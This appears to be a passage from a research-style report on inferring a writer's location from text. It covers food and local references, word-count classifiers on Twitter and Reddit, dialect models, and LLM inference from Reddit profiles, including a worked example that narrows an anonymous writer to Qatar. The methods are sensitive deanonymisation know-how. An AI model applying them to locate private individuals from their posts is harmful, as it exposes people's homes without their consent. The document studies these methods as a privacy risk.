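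Sports clubs have the same problem. In Louf and colleagues' Midwestern region, 40 of the 50 most characteristic words were about team sports, and club names such as "Cubs" and "Chiefs" were typical too. But famous clubs have fans who have never been near the ground, and people who move away tend to keep their team. Manchester United has supporters on every continent, so mentioning the club is poor evidence that a writer lives in Manchester. Someone who goes to watch a fifth-tier side every other Saturday, though, almost certainly lives nearby.

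### Why some foods mark a town and others mark nothing

People write about meals far more freely than about their address, and few think of lunch as personal information. A food can point to one town, as the parmo does, or to a large region. In Louf and colleagues' data, "grits" (a porridge of ground corn) was characteristic of the American south-east and "queso" of the region around Texas. Drinks can also indicate location, and a classifier trained on German posts picked out local beers, as the next section describes.

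The time of year when a writer mentions local produce can also indicate where they live. Someone who picks the first cherries in December is in the southern hemisphere, and someone whose neighbours are all roasting green chiles in September may well be in New Mexico. Supermarkets import fruit all year round, so picking cherries is stronger evidence of location than eating them.

A dish is even weaker evidence of where a writer lives if it has been widely exported. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* includes "I ate some Spanish ham yesterday" in its software's instructions as an example of a place word that doesn't refer to a place. Mentions of paella and pizza should likewise not be read as references to Spain and Italy. Tourists are a subtler problem, because a regional dish is new to them and they may write about it more than residents do.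 The wording often helps distinguish the two, since "Finally tried a parmo" suggests a visitor and "the parmo place has put its prices up again" suggests a resident.

Many dishes come from more than one country. Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, collected 1,147 dishes with Russian names and 823 with Ukrainian names, and had annotators research where each came from. About 20% of the dishes in the Russian set and 27% of those in the Ukrainian set had more than one country of origin. For the cake chak-chak, the annotators listed Russia (for its Tatars and Bashkirs), Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

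Lavrouk and colleagues also asked language models from 2024 where the dishes came from. The models named Russia too often when the question was in Russian, and Ukraine too often when it was in Ukrainian. When the researchers asked several popular chatbots in Russian about kivirma, a pastry from the Gagauzia region of Moldova, each named a different post-Soviet country, and none was right. A similar bias could affect guesses about people. If a Russian speaker in Moldova writes about home cooking, a model might place them in Russia because the language influences its guess more than the dish does.

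More recent models can often identify the regional cuisine a dish belongs to, at least when given its name. In *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave three models the names of 189 Chinese dishes, with any words that gave away the cuisine removed, and asked them to choose the right regional cuisine from four. The models were right 67% to 70% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. With photographs of the finished dishes instead of names, the same models were right 51% to 60% of the time. So a caption that names a dish may reveal more about its regional origin than a photograph does. But identifying a dish as Sichuanese isn't enough to locate the person eating it, since there are Sichuan restaurants all over China and in most large cities elsewhere.

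### Three and a half million tweets about meals

*Analyzing the Language of Food on Social Media* (Fried, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of whether what people write about food reveals where they live. The researchers collected about 3.5 million tweets with hashtags such as #breakfast, #brunch and #supper between October 2013 and May 2014. They matched 562,547 of these tweets to an American state using the location in the user's profile. They preferred profiles to geotags partly because a geotag on a meal eaten on holiday gives the holiday location rather than the user's home.

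They then tried to remove the easy clues: web addresses, usernames, the names of states and of the 250 largest cities, and nicknames such as "#sanfran". They pooled the remaining text for each place, trained a classifier on the earliest 80% of the tweets, and had it identify each place from the other 20%. In some runs the classifier could use every word, and in others only hashtags or a fixed list of 809 food-related words. Some runs added "topics", groups of words that tend to occur in similar contexts, such as "chicken", "baked", "beans" and "fried".

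| What the classifier could use | City (15 options) | State (51 options, including Washington, D.C.) | Region (4 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 6.7% | 2.0% | 25% |
| Food words only | 40.0% | 33.3% | 50% |
| All words | 66.7% | 60.8% | 50% |
| All words and topics | 80.0% | 66.7% | 75% |
| Food words, hashtags and topics | 86.7% | 54.9% | 75% |

These success rates are for identifying whole cities, not individual people. Each city counted as a single test item, so 40% means that the classifier recognised six of 15 cities, each from the pooled food words of everyone there. It also needed a lot of text. When Fried and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the version with all words and topics did no better on cities than random guessing. What one person writes about food would amount to far less text than even that reduced set.

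The filter also missed some place names. The most useful features for recognising cities included "#cbus", a nickname for Columbus, and "#fishtown", a neighbourhood in Philadelphia. "#pdx", the code for Portland's airport, helped to identify the West. The higher figures in the table therefore partly reflect place names that should have been removed. The results for food words alone are cleaner because a fixed list keeps nicknames out, and the classifier still got 17 of 51 states right, far more than the one expected from random guessing.

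To find each state's most distinctive food, Fried and colleagues multiplied how often a word occurred in the state by a factor that shrinks as more states use the word. This keeps common words such as "eat" from ranking first everywhere. Grits ranked first in several southern states, and seafood such as halibut, cod and clam did in states on both coasts. Rich, Haddadi and Hospedales (2016), in *Towards Bottom-Up Analysis of Social Food*, note that Texas got brisket, as one might expect, and that North Dakota got flan, which is harder to explain. A small sample may be the reason. Wyoming, the state with the fewest tweets, had only 339, and in a sample of that size a few people's tweets could make almost any dessert rank first. "Prune" also appeared on the map because it is the name of a popular restaurant.

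The distinctive features for cities included tacos in Austin, "jerk" in Chicago and "#vegetarian" in San Francisco. Regions differed in which meal people tagged: breakfast in the Midwest, brunch in the Northeast, lunch in the South and dinner in the West. Nobody would think to hide which meal they tag, but this clue is almost useless for locating a single writer. Food may distinguish urban from rural areas better than it distinguishes regions. Rich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which tweets from urban areas mentioned more avocado and crab, and those from rural areas more pizza, chocolate and ice cream.

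Fried and colleagues' maps also show how migration makes food a less reliable clue to location. Tweets about Vietnamese food clustered in Vietnam and California, and tweets about Italian food clustered in Italy and New York. A writer who makes pho every Sunday could live in Hanoi or Los Angeles, and if they live in Los Angeles, the habit may be better evidence of where their family came from than of where they live now.

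A follow-up study, *What does the language of foods say about us?* (Van, Musa and colleagues, 2019), used 24 million tweets to predict whether each state was above the median for type 2 diabetes, income, poverty and education. It did not try to locate anyone, but it found that food talk changed noticeably between 2013 and 2017, so a location classifier trained on food words from 2013 would gradually become outdated.

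### Karak, 28 and the Industrial Area

A single food word is rarely enough to locate a writer, but combining it with other references can narrow the area quickly. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. The text names no country, city or currency, but the writer complains about rush-hour traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", says that "the Mall" was crowded before Maghrib, and resents having paid 28 for "karak and snacks". They also remember coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening ceremony of the Asian Games.

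Makhlouf and colleagues, who work at universities in Doha, consider the roundabout and the mall typical of the Gulf and the wider Middle East, and the Industrial Area, the karak and the price strong indicators of Qatar. That conclusion is probably right, but some of these cues are weaker than they look and others stronger.

Karak is strong, milky, spiced tea. South Asian migrants brought it to the Gulf, where it is now an everyday drink in several countries, so mentioning it suggests the Gulf but not Qatar in particular. Maghrib is the Muslim prayer at sunset. Muslims everywhere pray it, but casually using it to tell the time suggests that the writer lives where people generally know when it is. This usage is weaker evidence of the writer's religion, because non-Muslims in Doha hear the call to prayer too.

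The price is a stronger clue to the country than it seems. In Qatari riyals, 28 is a little under $8, which is expensive for tea and snacks but believable, and it is worth nearly the same in Emirati dirhams or Saudi riyals. In Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman, whose currencies are worth about ten times as much, it would be more than $70. Makhlouf and colleagues give "Kuwait", "Qatar" and "Bahrain" as an example of a model's possible answers, and the price alone should rule out Kuwait and Bahrain.

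That leaves Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Karak is less common in Saudi Arabia, so the main alternative to Qatar is the Emirates. The Emirates have about 11 million people to Qatar's 3 million, which favours them, but the place names probably outweigh that. Emirati cities also have industrial areas, but people usually add a number or a district, as in Sharjah's Industrial Area 10. In Doha, "Industrial Area" is the name of the district. Doha also has a shopping centre called simply The Mall, which would explain the capital letter. If these two names together are ten times as likely in a text from Qatar as in one from the Emirates, then by Bayes' rule the odds on Qatar go from 3:11 to 30:11, a probability of about 73%.

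None of these cues would have been enough alone, but together they narrow the location because each makes different places less likely. The price rules out Kuwait, where karak is common, and karak makes Riyadh less likely, although the price would fit there. A cue adds much less if it counts against the same places as another. Once karak has suggested the Gulf, Maghrib barely changes the odds, since most people who drink karak in the Gulf also know when Maghrib is. A guesser who counted the two as independent evidence would be overconfident.

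The 2010 Asian Games were in Guangzhou, China, but they could mislead a guesser who associates the Games with Doha, the 2006 host. Makhlouf and colleagues sensibly use them only to estimate the writer's age. If anything, the memory is slight evidence against a childhood in the Gulf, because the ceremony was on a Friday, when schools there are closed. The writer may have grown up in India or the Philippines and moved to Doha later, as many of its residents did. They may also have misremembered, or someone may have made the text up.

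If the evidence identifies a region but not a specific place within it, a guesser can name only the region, such as "the Gulf". *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit posts with estimated home locations, does this automatically. Its model first predicts whether a user is in the United States and then predicts the state, but it keeps only the country if no state clearly stands out.

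### From an indirect description to coordinates

A writer can also describe a location by its relation to other places, as in "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". Finding that spot requires looking up the coordinates of the two towns and working out what "midway between" means on a map.

Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, found that language models were better at working out a place's position from the coordinates of other places than at recalling it. They tested the two abilities separately, using 1,000 descriptions of places from Wikipedia. When they gave the models a place's name and country and asked for its position from memory, the average error was between 215 and 333 km, depending on the model and the form of the answer. When they withheld the name but supplied the description and the coordinates of the places it mentioned, the three models' average errors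 were 36, 83 and 92 km.

An ordinary mapping service can make up for a model's poor memory of where places are, though not perfectly. With a smaller model trained for the task, the average error was 136 km when Masis and O'Connor supplied the correct coordinates and 241 km when the coordinates came from Google Maps. The models sometimes dropped a minus sign, which put a place in the wrong hemisphere, and errors that large raise the average. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, and current assistants can search for places while they answer.

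Language models locate descriptions of places much better after training on records from the same region. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025), in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, used museum and herbarium records in which collectors describe where they found a plant or fungus. One fungus came from near Pipson Creek in New Zealand, a kilometre north of Makarora and roughly ten north of Lake Wanaka. A person may need 5 to 15 minutes to turn such a description into coordinates and a margin of error. After regional training, a small open model placed an average of 65% of descriptions within 10 km across the datasets. In New York State, it placed 85% within 10 km and 67% within 1 km.

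For the whole United States, the same method put only 7% within 1 km. Fernando and colleagues suspected that the records were too thinly spread for the model to learn local names. When they enlarged the dataset from about 30,000 records to 150,000, the share rose to 18%. Someone who already knows a writer's state or city therefore has a smaller area to search and can search it more accurately.

Some places have names that no map lists, such as local nicknames for parks. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) tests whether a model can locate such a place from what people have written about it. The researchers replaced the names of real places with the made-up name "Kolombo" so that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could not rely on memorized locations. They gave it descriptions from specimen records that mentioned each place, along with the specimens' coordinates,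 and asked for a single location. Having the model explain its reasoning made the answers more accurate. In principle, someone could locate a place known by a nickname like "the Rec" in the same way, if enough people had written about where they were in relation to it.

These accuracy figures probably overstate how well a model could locate an ordinary comment, because collectors, unlike forum users, write their labels so that others can find the spot again. The coordinates are also those of the place described, which may not be the writer's home. Still, Masis and O'Connor warn that applying such methods to social media posts could expose anonymous users. For example, a person who writes that they can hear the stadium from their kitchen and walk to the ferry in five minutes has described where they live much as a collector describes where a fungus was found.

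## How statistical models turn word counts into a location

Fried and colleagues' classifier associated tacos with Austin based only on counts of the words people used in each city. It had no information about what a taco is. Most text geolocation software from before large language models works this way. It treats bus numbers, dialect words and snacks alike, as strings of letters that are more common in some places than in others, so it can also use cues that have never appeared in a dialect survey.

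### From geotagged posts to word counts

The method starts with posts whose location is already known. For *Text-Based Twitter User Geolocation Prediction*, Han, Cook and Baldwin (2014) used tweets from September 2011 to February 2012. They kept only geotagged English tweets from near a city, and removed duplicates and automatic check-ins ("I'm at ..."), which state the location outright. Only about one tweet in 300 passed these filters in a two-month sample, but the filtering still left 12 million tweets from 1.4 million users. They combined each user's tweets into one document and treated the city where most of the tweets came from as the user's home.

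The next step is to divide the map into areas, or cells. Wing and Baldridge (2011), in *Simple Supervised Document Geolocation with Geodesic Grids*, laid a grid over the whole earth. Half-degree squares give 259,200 cells, which measure about 56 by 55 km at the equator. Smaller cells allow a more precise answer, but each contains less text, so its word counts are less reliable. Han and colleagues used cities instead, merging smaller places into the largest city within 50 km in the same region and dropping any that still had fewer than 100,000 people. This left 3,709 cities worldwide. A city is a more natural unit than a square, but this system always assigns someone in a remote village to the wrong place.

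The program then counts how often each word occurs in each cell and divides by the total number of words there. Wing and Baldridge mapped some of these frequencies for Wikipedia articles. "Mountain" was common around the Rockies and the Alps, and "wine" in France, Chile and South Africa. "Barbecue" was common in Texas but also had a big spike in the Philippine province of Cebu, where it is evidently popular.

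If nobody in the sample from a small town wrote "barbecue", the town's frequency for the word is zero, and the formula below would rule the town out for anyone who uses it. Programs therefore "smooth" the counts by giving every unseen word a small probability. Cheng and colleagues also tried using word frequencies from the surrounding area, so that a town near Houston with no recorded use of "rockets" would get a higher probability for the word than a town in Maine with none.

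### Choosing location-indicative words

Most words give very little evidence of where a writer lives. "Today" and "iphone", for example, are common everywhere. Han and colleagues use the term "location-indicative words" for those concentrated enough in space to help a model place a writer. Some are used mainly in one city, such as "yinz" (the plural "you" in Pittsburgh) or Philadelphia's "hoagie". Others, such as "tram" and "ferry", are common in a limited set of cities.

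Han and colleagues compared twelve ways of picking out these words automatically. One that did well is the information gain ratio, which rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a writer is equally likely to be in any of four cities, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The information gain of a word is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, once you know whether the writer uses the word:

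IG(w) = H(city) − H(city | w)

The ratio divides this by the uncertainty about whether a writer uses the word at all:

IGR(w) = IG(w) / H(w)

Suppose there are 1,000 writers, 250 in each of four cities. Ten of them use "yinz", all in Pittsburgh. Half of the 1,000 use "beach": 175 in one city, 125 in another and 100 in each of the other two. The information gain is higher for "beach" (about 0.04 bits) than for "yinz" (about 0.02), but only because so many people use "beach". Dividing each gain by H(w), which is 1 bit for "beach" and 0.08 for "yinz", gives ratios of about 0.04 and 0.25, so "yinz" ranks well above "beach".

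On a public dataset of North American tweets, choosing words by this ratio raised the share of users placed in the right city by 10.6 percentage points over the benchmark methods and cut the median error by 209 km.

Cheng and colleagues judged how local a word was by how its use was spread across the map. For each word they found a centre and fitted the curve C × d^−α, where d is the distance from the centre, C is how common the word is at the centre and α is how quickly its use falls off with distance. A high α means a local word. "Casino" was centred on Las Vegas. The centre for "redsox" was at sea, about 50 miles east of Boston, probably because the team's fans live along a coast and the curve assumes they live all around the centre.

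### Scoring a new writer

To locate a new writer, the program calculates a score for every cell and picks the highest. The standard formula is called naive Bayes:

score(c) = P(c) × P(w₁ | c)^n₁ × P(w₂ | c)^n₂ × ...

P(c) is the base rate, the share of all writers who live in cell c. P(w₁ | c) is w₁'s share of all the words written in that cell, and n₁ is the number of times the new writer used w₁. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities, because multiplying thousands of tiny numbers soon gives a result too small for a computer to store.

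This is Bayes' rule from the first section, applied to every cell. Suppose Philadelphia has three times as many writers as Pittsburgh, "hoagie" is four times as common in Philadelphia, and "yinz" is 100 times as common in Pittsburgh. If a writer uses each word once, the odds on Pittsburgh against Philadelphia are 1/3 × 1/4 × 100, or about 8 to 1. A word that is equally common in both cities doesn't change the odds. If the writer uses none of the selected words, the formula returns the city with the most writers.

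Removing common words helps even if they should have no effect, because their measured frequencies differ slightly between cells by chance. A writer may use these words thousands of times, so the small errors add up. Common words affected Cheng and colleagues' first formula even more, because it added up the cities' shares of each word and gave the most weight to the most frequent words.

The program picks a cell and usually reports its midpoint as the location. It could instead predict latitude and longitude directly, but this works badly when the evidence points to two places. *Continuous Representation of Location for Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology* (Rahimi, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) gives the example of Norwalk, a city in both Connecticut and California. A model trained to minimize average squared error would place someone who mentions Norwalk in the middle of the country, far from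 both cities. The paper proposes a network that outputs several overlapping areas with a probability for each, so it can put one in the east and another in the west.

### Why two cues are worth less than their product

In the forum example from the first section, a phrase with a likelihood ratio of 200 raised the odds that a writer lived in a certain small town from 1:999 to 200:999, or about 17%. Now suppose the writer also mentions a local bakery, and this second cue has a likelihood ratio of 50. If the two cues are independent, the odds become:

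200:999 × 50 = 10,000:999

That is a probability of about 91%. Neither cue would have been enough alone, since the bakery by itself gives only about 5%.

Independence here means that residents who use the phrase are no more likely than other residents to mention the bakery, and that the same is true among outsiders. The cues will often not be independent among outsiders. Of the forum's 100,000 writers, 20 residents and about 100 outsiders use the phrase. If 25% of residents and 0.5% of outsiders mention the bakery, which gives the ratio of 50, then with independent cues about five residents and, on average, 0.5 outsiders would do both.

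Many of the 100 outsiders who use the phrase probably grew up in the town, so they are also likely to remember the bakery. If ten of them mention it, then 15 writers use both cues, and only five of those writers live in the town. The probability that a writer who uses both cues lives there is therefore 33%, not 91%. Among people who use the phrase, mentioning the bakery has a likelihood ratio of only 2.5.

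Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that, for a given location, each word occurs independently of the others. It treats even repeated uses of one word as separate evidence, so ten mentions of a hoagie in a story about a single lunch count as ten clues. The highest-scoring cell may still be the right one, because the same exaggeration often affects all the cells that fit. But its estimated probability can be far too high, especially for a long text.

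### Results on Twitter from 2010 to 2017

In *A Latent Variable Model for Geographic Lexical Variation*, Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues (2010) used one week of geotagged tweets from about 9,500 people in the United States. They wanted to separate where people live from what they are talking about, so their model learned topics such as sport and regional versions of each. For instance, "Celtics" was more common in the Boston version of the basketball topic. The model also picked up slang, such as "koo" in Northern California and "coo" in Southern California, both meaning "cool".

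The model's median error was 494 km, compared with 644 km for a version with only one topic, so separating the topics helped. It predicted the right region out of four for 58% of users and the right state for 24%. Always guessing the most common state would have been right for 27%, although the model was not trained to predict states.

Cheng and colleagues trained their system on 130,689 Americans who had named a city in their profile, and tested it on about 5,100 others who had each posted more than 1,000 tweets. Using all words, it placed only 10% of them within 100 miles (161 km) of home. Keeping only local words raised this to 50%, and smoothing between neighbouring areas raised it to 51%. The average error was still 535 miles (861 km), so many of the other guesses were far off. For 79% of users, though, at least one of the system's first five guesses was within 100 miles.

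The amount of text mattered too. For one test user, who lived in Salt Lake City, the system favoured Chicago after 10 tweets and was divided between Salt Lake City, Milwaukee and several cities in California after 100. Salt Lake City was narrowly ahead by 300 tweets and well ahead by 500. Across all users, though, 100 tweets were enough to place more than 40% within 100 miles of their actual location, so most of the useful information came from those early tweets.

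Wing and Baldridge tested their grid on Eisenstein and colleagues' tweets and got a median error of 479 km, slightly better than the more complicated topic model. On Wikipedia articles with known coordinates, the median error was 11.8 km. An article about a monument is full of names from its surroundings, whereas a person's tweets can be about anything. Their method for Wikipedia compared the article's word frequencies with each cell's using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this setup amounts to naive Bayes without the base rate.

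Han and colleagues built a system that chose among more than 3,000 cities worldwide. It identified the right city for 12.6% of users when it had only their geotagged tweets, and for 28.0% when the researchers added tweets without geotags. A post can therefore help locate its author even with geotags turned off. Users who wrote in Indonesian were easier to place than those who wrote in English, because fewer countries use Indonesian. Adding profile information, such as the time zone and the user's own description of where they lived, raised accuracy to 49.1% and reduced the median error to 9 km.

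They also tested the system on tweets from about a year later. Accuracy fell moderately, mainly because the part that relied on users' descriptions of their location became less reliable. The part that used tweet text held up well, so a writer can't count on a model of local vocabulary going out of date quickly.

In 2017 the best text-only results came from a small neural network described in *A Neural Model for User Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology* (Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017). It used the same kind of word counts as earlier systems and learned how much weight to give each word. Unlike naive Bayes, it could learn to give less weight to words that usually occur together. On Eisenstein and colleagues' dataset, its median error was 380 km, and it placed 40% of users within 161 km. On a much larger American dataset with 449,000 users, the median error was 91 km, and 55% were within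 161 km. For 1.3 million users worldwide, the figures were 373 km and 36%.

Seven years of better methods reduced the median error on the same small dataset by less than a quarter, from 494 to 380 km. When the same network was trained on far more tweets, its median error was about a quarter as large. The extra data probably explains much of that gap, but it may not explain all of it because the test users also differed. Errors were largest in states with few training users, such as Montana and Maine. In most of the worst errors that Rahimi and colleagues sampled, the network placed someone from the eastern United States in the West, particularly in Los Angeles or San Francisco.

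### Adding the people a writer talks to

People on social media interact a lot with others who live near them. A network-based method starts with users whose location is known and passes their locations along to the people they mention, then to the people those people mention, and so on. It can locate a user who writes nothing local if some of their contacts are easy to place.

Rahimi and colleagues combined this method with their text model by adding the text-based guess for each user as if it were another contact. The table gives the median errors. It shows the text model they used in the combination, which did slightly worse alone than their best text model.

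| Dataset | Text alone | Network alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,500 US users | 389 km | 60 km | 61 km |
| 449,000 US users | 120 km | 116 km | 77 km |
| 1.3 million users worldwide | 415 km | 279 km | 104 km |

In the smallest dataset, nearly all the accuracy came from the network, and adding text did not improve the median error. In the worldwide dataset, combining the two was far more accurate than using either alone, and the mean error fell from 2,525 km with the network alone to 1,280 km with both. This is probably because some users have no useful contacts in the data, so the network method has almost no information about where they live, while their text gives at least a rough idea.

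A writer's control over this evidence is limited. They can avoid local words, but they can't stop a neighbour from mentioning them.

### Reddit, where posts carry no geotags

All of these systems learned from Twitter users who had shared a location. Reddit has no geotags and no location field in its profiles, so Harrigian (2018), in *Geocoding Without Geotags*, collected training data by searching for threads with titles like "Where do you live?" The 1,200 chosen threads included one that asked Liverpool fans where they followed the club from and another that asked people what rent they paid and where.

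A program looked for place names in the answers. It ignored replies to other people's comments and any comment containing words such as "born" or "moving", which might refer to a former or future home. This gave home locations for 65,245 users, though some only to the level of a state or country. In a hand check of 500, the program had extracted the location correctly 96.6% of the time.

Harrigian then removed the comments that had supplied the locations and tried to predict each user's location from up to 1,000 of their other comments. The most useful words resembled the local references in the previous section. For Ohio they included "jenis" and "graeters", after two ice-cream makers from the state, and for Belgium they included "jupiler", a beer, and "azerty", the keyboard layout used there.

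For users in the United States, words alone gave a median error of 295 miles (475 km). Adding the subreddits where people posted and the times of day they posted reduced it to 157 miles (253 km), with 45% of users placed within 100 miles. For users worldwide, the same additions reduced the median error from 590 miles (950 km) to 266 miles (428 km). Posting times helped mainly in the worldwide data, where they can indicate whether a user is European or American. Nearly all of the improvement for Americans came from the subreddits, many of which are for a particular city or university.

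Using a model trained on Twitter avoids the labelling, and it located Americans on Reddit almost as well as a model trained on Reddit when both used only words, with a median error of 326 miles compared with 295. It did much worse worldwide, with a median error of 1,829 miles compared with 590. Harrigian's method was simpler than the best ones available in 2018, so these figures are not the limit of what was possible on Reddit then.

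### Teaching regional variation to pretrained models

Counting words ignores their order and context, so these systems cannot determine which of the two meanings of "Coke" a sentence uses. Pretrained language models, the smaller predecessors of today's LLMs, use context. They learn by filling in words hidden in ordinary text, which teaches them a lot about language but doesn't directly link it to places.

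In *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues used an extra stage of training to link words to places in a pretrained model. They hid words in geotagged posts and had the model predict both the missing word and the post's latitude and longitude at each gap. To do well at both, the model had to learn which words and contexts go with which places. They compared the result with a model trained on the same posts without the coordinates.

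For tweets from Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia, the coordinates reduced the median error from 16.7 to 12.1 km after both models had also trained on the geolocation task itself. For tweets from Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the error fell from 101 to 97 km. For German-language posts from the app Jodel, it fell only from 196 to about 194 km.

In a second test, Hofmann and colleagues added "This is" and a blank to the end of each post and had the models fill in the name of a city, which they had not been specifically trained to do. The Balkan data had 14 cities to choose from, so random guessing would be right 7% of the time. The model trained only on text was right 14% of the time, and the best model also trained on coordinates was right 32%. The text-only model almost always named Belgrade, Sarajevo or Zagreb, the cities whose names it had seen most often. The models trained on coordinates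 also named smaller cities, and their mistakes were often close by, such as naming Rijeka, the next large city along the Croatian coast, for a post from Pula.

Given pairs such as *porodica* and *obitelj*, the usual Serbian and Croatian words for "family", the text-only model picked the one in the original post 87% of the time, compared with 91% for the model with coordinates. The text-only model had learned which regional words go together, but was much worse at connecting them to the name of a city.

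### Jodel posts and the limits of short texts

Posts on the social media app Jodel are a good test of how well these methods handle dialect, because users are anonymous and only see posts from nearby. *Capturing Regional Variation with Distributed Place Representations and Geographic Retrofitting* (Hovy and Purschke, 2018) uses 16.8 million Jodel posts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, collected in spring 2017. Hovy and Purschke removed the names of people, places and organisations that their software recognised, so that the system would have to rely mostly on other words.

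They then had it choose among 100 cities. It was right 26% of the time, compared with 3% for always guessing the most common city, and its median error was 145 km. The text clearly still contained clues to location after the place names were removed. But each test item was a whole thread of at least 100 words, usually with several people from the same area taking part, which is much easier to place than one person's comment.

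Single posts are harder to locate, and many contain nothing regional. In *Mapping German Tweets to Geographic Regions*, Scheffler, Gontrum and colleagues (2014) selected tweets with regional features and assigned only those to one of seven dialect regions. Up to 50% of these assignments were correct, compared with about 14% for random guessing. That accuracy does not apply to the tweets they left out.

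In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, the researchers used Jodel posts without selecting regional ones. The posts averaged 11.5 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, one multilingual and one German, on 200,000 posts per region. They divided the map in three ways. The first followed national borders, the second also split Germany into north and south, and the third split the south again into east and west. The two models performed almost identically, and these are the German one's results:

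| Regions | Random guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Austria, Germany, Switzerland) | 33% | 74.9% |
| 4 (Germany split in two) | 25% | 58.4% |
| 5 (Germany split in three) | 20% | 47.6% |

Accuracy would fall somewhat with more regions simply because there are more wrong answers. But the model's improvement over random guessing, measured as a share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, also fell from about 62% with three regions to 45% with four and 35% with five, so the extra options don't seem to be the whole explanation. The new regions are also harder to tell apart. People in Switzerland often write in dialect or in French, while people on either side of a line through southern Germany mostly write standard German. The dividing lines follow a parallel and a meridian, so neighbouring towns with the same dialect can end up in different regions.

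The researchers used a leave-one-word-out test to find which words the model relied on, since a court or an investigator can't check a bare prediction. They ran a post through the model and recorded the score for the predicted region. They then deleted one word, ran the post again and noted how far the score fell. If a post scores 0.9 for Switzerland, but 0.6 without *isch* ("is"), the impact of *isch* is 0.3. They repeated this for every word and kept the five with the highest impact in each post.

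To find a region's most influential words, they averaged these scores across posts and took the top 100. They excluded words that had appeared in only one post's top five or had supported more than one region. About 14% of the remaining words were place names or related items, such as *Zürich* and *Österreicher* ("Austrian"). This figure is a share of the word list and does not measure how much accuracy the model would lose without those words.

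A dialect expert would recognise many of the other words. For Austria they included *Oasch* ("arse"), spelled as people there pronounce it, and *Matura*, the school-leaving exam. Forms of *gucken* ("to look") pointed to northern Germany, where the verb is a well-known regional form. The influential words for the south-east included local beers and *Ritter* ("knight"), which is harder to explain. Two slang words that pointed to the south-west, *Möppes* and *Lörres*, may be more typical of Jodel than of any region, so an expert would have good reason to distrust a prediction that depended on either.

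The test covers only posts that the model placed correctly, so it cannot show which words cause errors. It also removes only one word at a time. If a post contains both *Zürich* and *isch*, deleting either may barely change the score because the other remains, so both would look unimportant.

Three correct answers out of four is a good result for posts this short. Shuy estimated that about 1% of American English is regional. As a rough illustration, if each word had a 1% chance of being regional, only about 11% of 11.5-word texts would contain any regional words, compared with 63% of 100-word texts. The share of regional words must be much higher in Swiss posts, which probably explains part of the model's success with the three countries.

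The researchers consider automatic classification by country reasonable, for instance to work out which police force has jurisdiction, but this seems optimistic for a single short post. They trained and tested the model on equal numbers of posts from each region, whereas Hovy and Purschke's collection had more than ten times as many threads from Germany as from Austria. If the model's mistakes were spread evenly among the countries and nobody corrected for this imbalance, only about 35% of the posts it labelled Austrian would come from Austria. An investigator with a longer text, or several posts from the same account, would have much more evidence.

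## How large language models infer a location

The classifier for Jodel posts learned from 200,000 labelled posts per region, but a large language model can infer a writer's location without such a training set. A user gives it the text and asks where the writer probably lives, and it returns a place, usually with reasons.

### What a general model can use

A word-counting program can connect "hook turn" with Melbourne only if enough people in its sample used the phrase there. A language model can learn the connection from text without a geotag, such as a page of road rules or a tourist's complaint about trams. It can therefore use cues that rarely or never appear in posts from the right city.

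A large language model can also use the meaning of a sentence. Staab and colleagues give an invented comment about who deserves a seat on public transport. The writer tells "ns guys" (young men doing national service) to sit down, complains about "kaypoh" (nosy) people in hawker centres, uses the particles "la" and "leh", and at such moments wishes "we still part of malaysia". The particles and hawker centres fit both Singapore and Malaysia, but the wish fits only a place that has left Malaysia, as Singapore did in 1965. A program that counts words would probably treat "malaysia" as evidence for Malaysia.

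A script collects the posts from one account and sends them to the model with a request for the writer's location. The model generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the answer usually covers the clues before naming one or more places. The script stores the guesses and moves on to the next account. Mireshghallah and Li class the victim of this kind of inference as a bystander because the writer need not have used an AI product at all.

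A model picks up something like base rates in training, although nothing in this procedure explicitly calculates a likelihood ratio. Staab and colleagues tested this with 2018 census data on people in New York who were born outside the United States. They had GPT-4 guess one fact about each of 1,000 people from a few other facts. For place of birth, the clues were the person's local area, income and citizenship status. GPT-4 almost matched a classifier trained on about 100,000 of these records.

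### 520 Reddit profiles

The main experiment by Staab and colleagues was the first comprehensive test of how well language models infer personal traits from text. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments posted between 2012 and early 2016. The comments came from 381 subreddits that the researchers thought likely to reveal personal information, many of them devoted to one city, state or country. Most profiles contained no more than about 4,000 characters, and the longest was about four and a half pages.

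The study covered eight traits: location, place of birth, age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status and income. Reddit records none of these, so the researchers labelled them by reading the comments. They did this themselves instead of hiring outside workers because the comments contained personal data. They also rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard the trait was to infer. They produced 1,184 labels and tested the models on the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3. Locations made up 232 of those, so fewer than half of the 520 writers had a location label in the test.

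The nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model received all of a writer's comments at once, without the subreddit names, and gave three guesses for every trait. For location, it had to name a place instead of choosing from a list, so a lucky guess was unlikely. A program compared the guesses with the labels, GPT-4 judged the free-text answers that did not match exactly, and a person checked the rest.

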